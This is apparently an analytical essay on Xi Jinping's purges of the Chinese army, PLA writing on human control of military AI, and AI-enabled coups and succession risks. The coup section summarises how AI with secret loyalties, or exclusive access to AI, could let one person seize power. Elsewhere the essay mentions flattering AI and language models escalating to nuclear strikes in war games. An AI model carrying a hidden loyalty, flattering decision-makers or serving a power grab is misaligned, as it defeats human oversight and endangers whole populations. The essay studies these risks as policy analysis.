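The October meeting of the Central Committee confirmed the removal of 34 members and alternates. 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists 16 of them, apparently the military cases, in a group headed by Zhang Youxia. The meeting also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, to the Politburo. Wu notes that the Politburo had been left with no members from the army. According to a New York Times report summarised in Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026), Zhang Shengmin has led the purges.

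The political scientist Jaehwan Lim writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that Zhang Shengmin has never commanded troops in the field, and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key military posts have permanent holders. Xi has begun to rebuild, and CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted full generals have taken over key commands. Lim pointed out in August that a single Central Committee meeting could refill the commission, but after the October meeting its only members were still Xi and Zhang.

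Nobody stopped Xi from removing his most senior general, so the army is currently a weak check on him. He may still feel unsafe, since a leader who trusted his generals would have less reason to remove so many. However, the charge of disloyalty doesn't prove there was a plot. Lim mentions speculation that Zhang Youxia and Liu had disagreed with Xi about how fast the army could modernise.

The purges have also reached the people who might build military AI. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) describes removals in the defence industry and personnel changes in military research organisations.

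### Whether AI is replacing distrusted officers

Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI, because Xi hopes that machines can make up for the commanders' shortcomings.

Chinese military purchasing gives this idea some support. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for technology used in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. In a later article that Lim discusses, they suggested that China's leaders might use AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

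Yet this concerns competence more than loyalty, because software that suggests where to send ships can help a poor commander but can't stop a disloyal one. The requests also predate Zhang Youxia's fall, and military rivalry could explain most of them. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reports that Chinese defence experts writing between 2020 and 2022 already saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called military AI a key front in great-power rivalry (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026). A collective leadership would probably have bought much of the same equipment.

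The purges could also worsen the dictator's information problem and make military AI less reliable, because planning systems would learn from the reports of frightened officers, who may exaggerate how ready their units are. Rules issued at the end of 2025 warned officers against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about false reporting. The danger is greatest in the tools meant to help Xi rely less on his officers' judgement. Lim expects less trouble with systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

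### What the army publishes about trusting AI

The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, insists that commanders must make the final decisions. Lim searched for phrases to that effect and found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. Articles that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the theme grew somewhat faster than AI coverage as a whole. On New Year's Eve 2024 the newspaper endorsed a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next.

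The most searching article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), came three weeks later from the PLA's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng, one of its two authors, designed the army's first large computer system for war games. Rong and Hu ask whether an army should let AGI fire weapons. They write that the weapons will deter enemies much less if it does not, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if it does. They mention research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks in war games, and doubt that people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

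Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control, but they urge the army not to fall behind. Their translator found no follow-up, and later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

In June 2026, PLA Daily also described AI that tells users what they want to hear as a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to Liu Zhen in the South China Morning Post. A leader who turned to AI because his generals flattered him might get flattering answers from it as well.

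These articles suggest that the army has official permission to be cautious about autonomous weapons. We can't tell from them what officers privately believe, because the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper. Officers also have an interest in arguing that they are irreplaceable, and they may mean something different by "human control" than Xi does. In the articles Lim studied, arguments about commanders and battlefields outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Officers may want a human commander to be able to overrule the machine, a power that a ruler worried about loyalty may not want commanders to have.

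### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi has been most explicit about nuclear weapons. When he met President Joe Biden in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

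The statement required little of Xi, who would hardly want any person or machine to launch a nuclear weapon without his order. It is also believable because it fits his interest in keeping command to himself. But it does not limit AI's influence on the decision, since a leader could personally order a launch in response to a false warning from an AI system.

Governments have not turned such statements into binding commitments. In November 2026, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*. The paper notes that governments have readily rejected the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons but have not formally renounced it. It considers AI and nuclear weapons a promising subject for agreement, but warns that strongman rule, like polarised politics in democracies, could obstruct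 a treaty.

Xi has since made similar promises to Trump. In September 2026 their governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The November understanding on human involvement went beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. AsiaOne says it covers military decisions that use AI, while Udinmwen says it covers major military action.

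### Who would command very capable AI

Chinese companies currently have the most practical control over the country's best models. They train the models, run many of the servers and know the models' flaws. The state can detain a company's managers or seize its computers, so a company could not openly defy Beijing for long. But the company could still mislead officials who understood the technology less well.

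A ministry or the army might take over a model once it became important to national security. The two security ministries would both want the model, and each would have reason to keep it from the other. The Party could instead give command of it to a commission or the Politburo. Under Hu, several leaders might then have had to agree before anyone used the system in a new way, but Xi would probably hold ultimate formal command.

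Formal command of an AI system would not guarantee Xi control over it, though. He could not tell from a model's parameters whom it would obey in a crisis, and even experts have no reliable way to find out. He would depend less on generals but more on engineers and the inspectors who checked their work.

### AI-enabled coups where power is already concentrated

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, because they would no longer need many people to cooperate. AI would not have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when other forces did not intervene.

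They describe three main routes, which look different in a country where one man already has most of the power.

| Route | How it works | What it would mean in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | The leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him | Xi already commands the army, so he would not need a coup, but he could rule with far fewer willing people |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Someone trains a system that appears to serve an institution but obeys a hidden master, and it may pass this loyalty on to the models it helps build | Xi would be an obvious target |
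| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or persuade before others can respond | Xi could use it against the rest of the elite, or a security chief could use it against Xi |

Davidson and his colleagues propose training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and sharing access among several groups. The first would be hard even to define in China, because the courts answer to the Party and the leader can change the rules. Xi has good reason to want inspectors to look for hidden loyalties to other people, but much less reason to let them object to a system loyal only to him.

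Sharing access might appeal to Xi for selfish reasons. Dictators often divide their security forces so that each can watch the others, and Xi could similarly buy AI from rival suppliers. That would protect him against one disloyal laboratory, but he would lose the safety benefits that some people expect from a single national project.

A ruler who used AI to avoid depending on soldiers' loyalty could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it. The same would be true of a sitting ruler who replaced his army with AI, because the soldiers he feared might refuse his orders are also the people who could disconnect a dangerous system.

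This gives Xi a good reason to keep people in charge of weapons, if he sees the danger. But his suspicion of his generals gives him a reason to rely on AI instead. There is no public evidence that he has begun to replace soldiers with AI because he doubts their loyalty, and AI could not yet replace most of them.

### A succession during rapid progress in AI

If Xi takes a fourth term at the 2027 Congress, it will run until 2032, when he will be 79. He could fall ill or die before then, and he has no heir. A succession struggle could easily coincide with rapid progress in AI, though nobody can predict either his health or the technology with much confidence.

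Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng and several allies arrested Mao's widow and three other radical leaders. They succeeded partly because the man in charge of the leaders' bodyguards took their side. In a future struggle, a contender with access to police AI might read rivals' messages and track their movements, and a contender who controlled automated weapons might not need the bodyguards. Training AI to obey "the Party" would not determine which side it obeyed, because each side would claim to speak for the Party.

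A struggle would also make it harder to deal with an AI accident. Officials might wait to see who won before halting a dangerous project, and a contender might rush an untested system into use. An American warning sent through the new incident channel could reach someone afraid to act on it.

Succession has also been the main way that communist countries have escaped one-man rule. After Stalin and Mao died, their colleagues could bring back more collective leadership partly because nobody inherited their personal hold over the army and police. If Xi's control rested on AI that passed intact to a single successor, his colleagues might not get the same chance.

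The 2027 Congress could reduce some of these risks by naming an heir and filling the military commission, but new commanders might not restrain Xi. Lim cites the analyst Joel Wuthnow, who expects the commanders who arrive in the late 2020s to be better qualified but to have less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war.

### Whether AI could make one-party rule permanent

Dictatorships have often ended because soldiers refused to shoot or members of the elite turned on one another. AI could make both less of a threat to a regime. A system trained to enforce a government's values could also fix them in place, because enforcement would depend less on people, who grow old and change their minds.

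In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), contributors disagree about how much worse this would be under Chinese rule. One argues that American voters would get several chances to change course before anything became permanent, and that courts and a free press would limit whoever was in charge. Another expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally. A critic replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to support household spending even in hard times.

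American elections would offer less protection if a president gained exclusive control of very capable AI and used it to stay in office. But China's leader does not face elections, and since Xi consolidated power, no colleagues can remove him. A more collective Chinese leadership might also use AI to make one-party rule permanent, since all its members would benefit, but it would be less likely to make one man's policies permanent. Deng could reverse Mao's economic policies only because Mao's hold on the Party ended when he died.

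Some people who write about the distant future expect permanent rule to be milder than it sounds. They think rulers censor and arrest people out of fear of losing power, so if AI made revolt hopeless, rulers could allow criticism and intervene only against violence.

The evidence so far is against the optimists, who expect a secure ruler to allow more freedom. Frantz and colleagues found that repression grows as dictators gather power, and Xu found that Chinese counties arrested more activists after adopting digital surveillance. However, none of the rulers in these studies was completely secure, and Xi's purges suggest that great power has not made him feel safe. The optimists could still be right about a ruler whom nobody could threaten. But he could withdraw the new freedoms whenever he liked, and people who warned that his AI was dangerous could not make him stop it.
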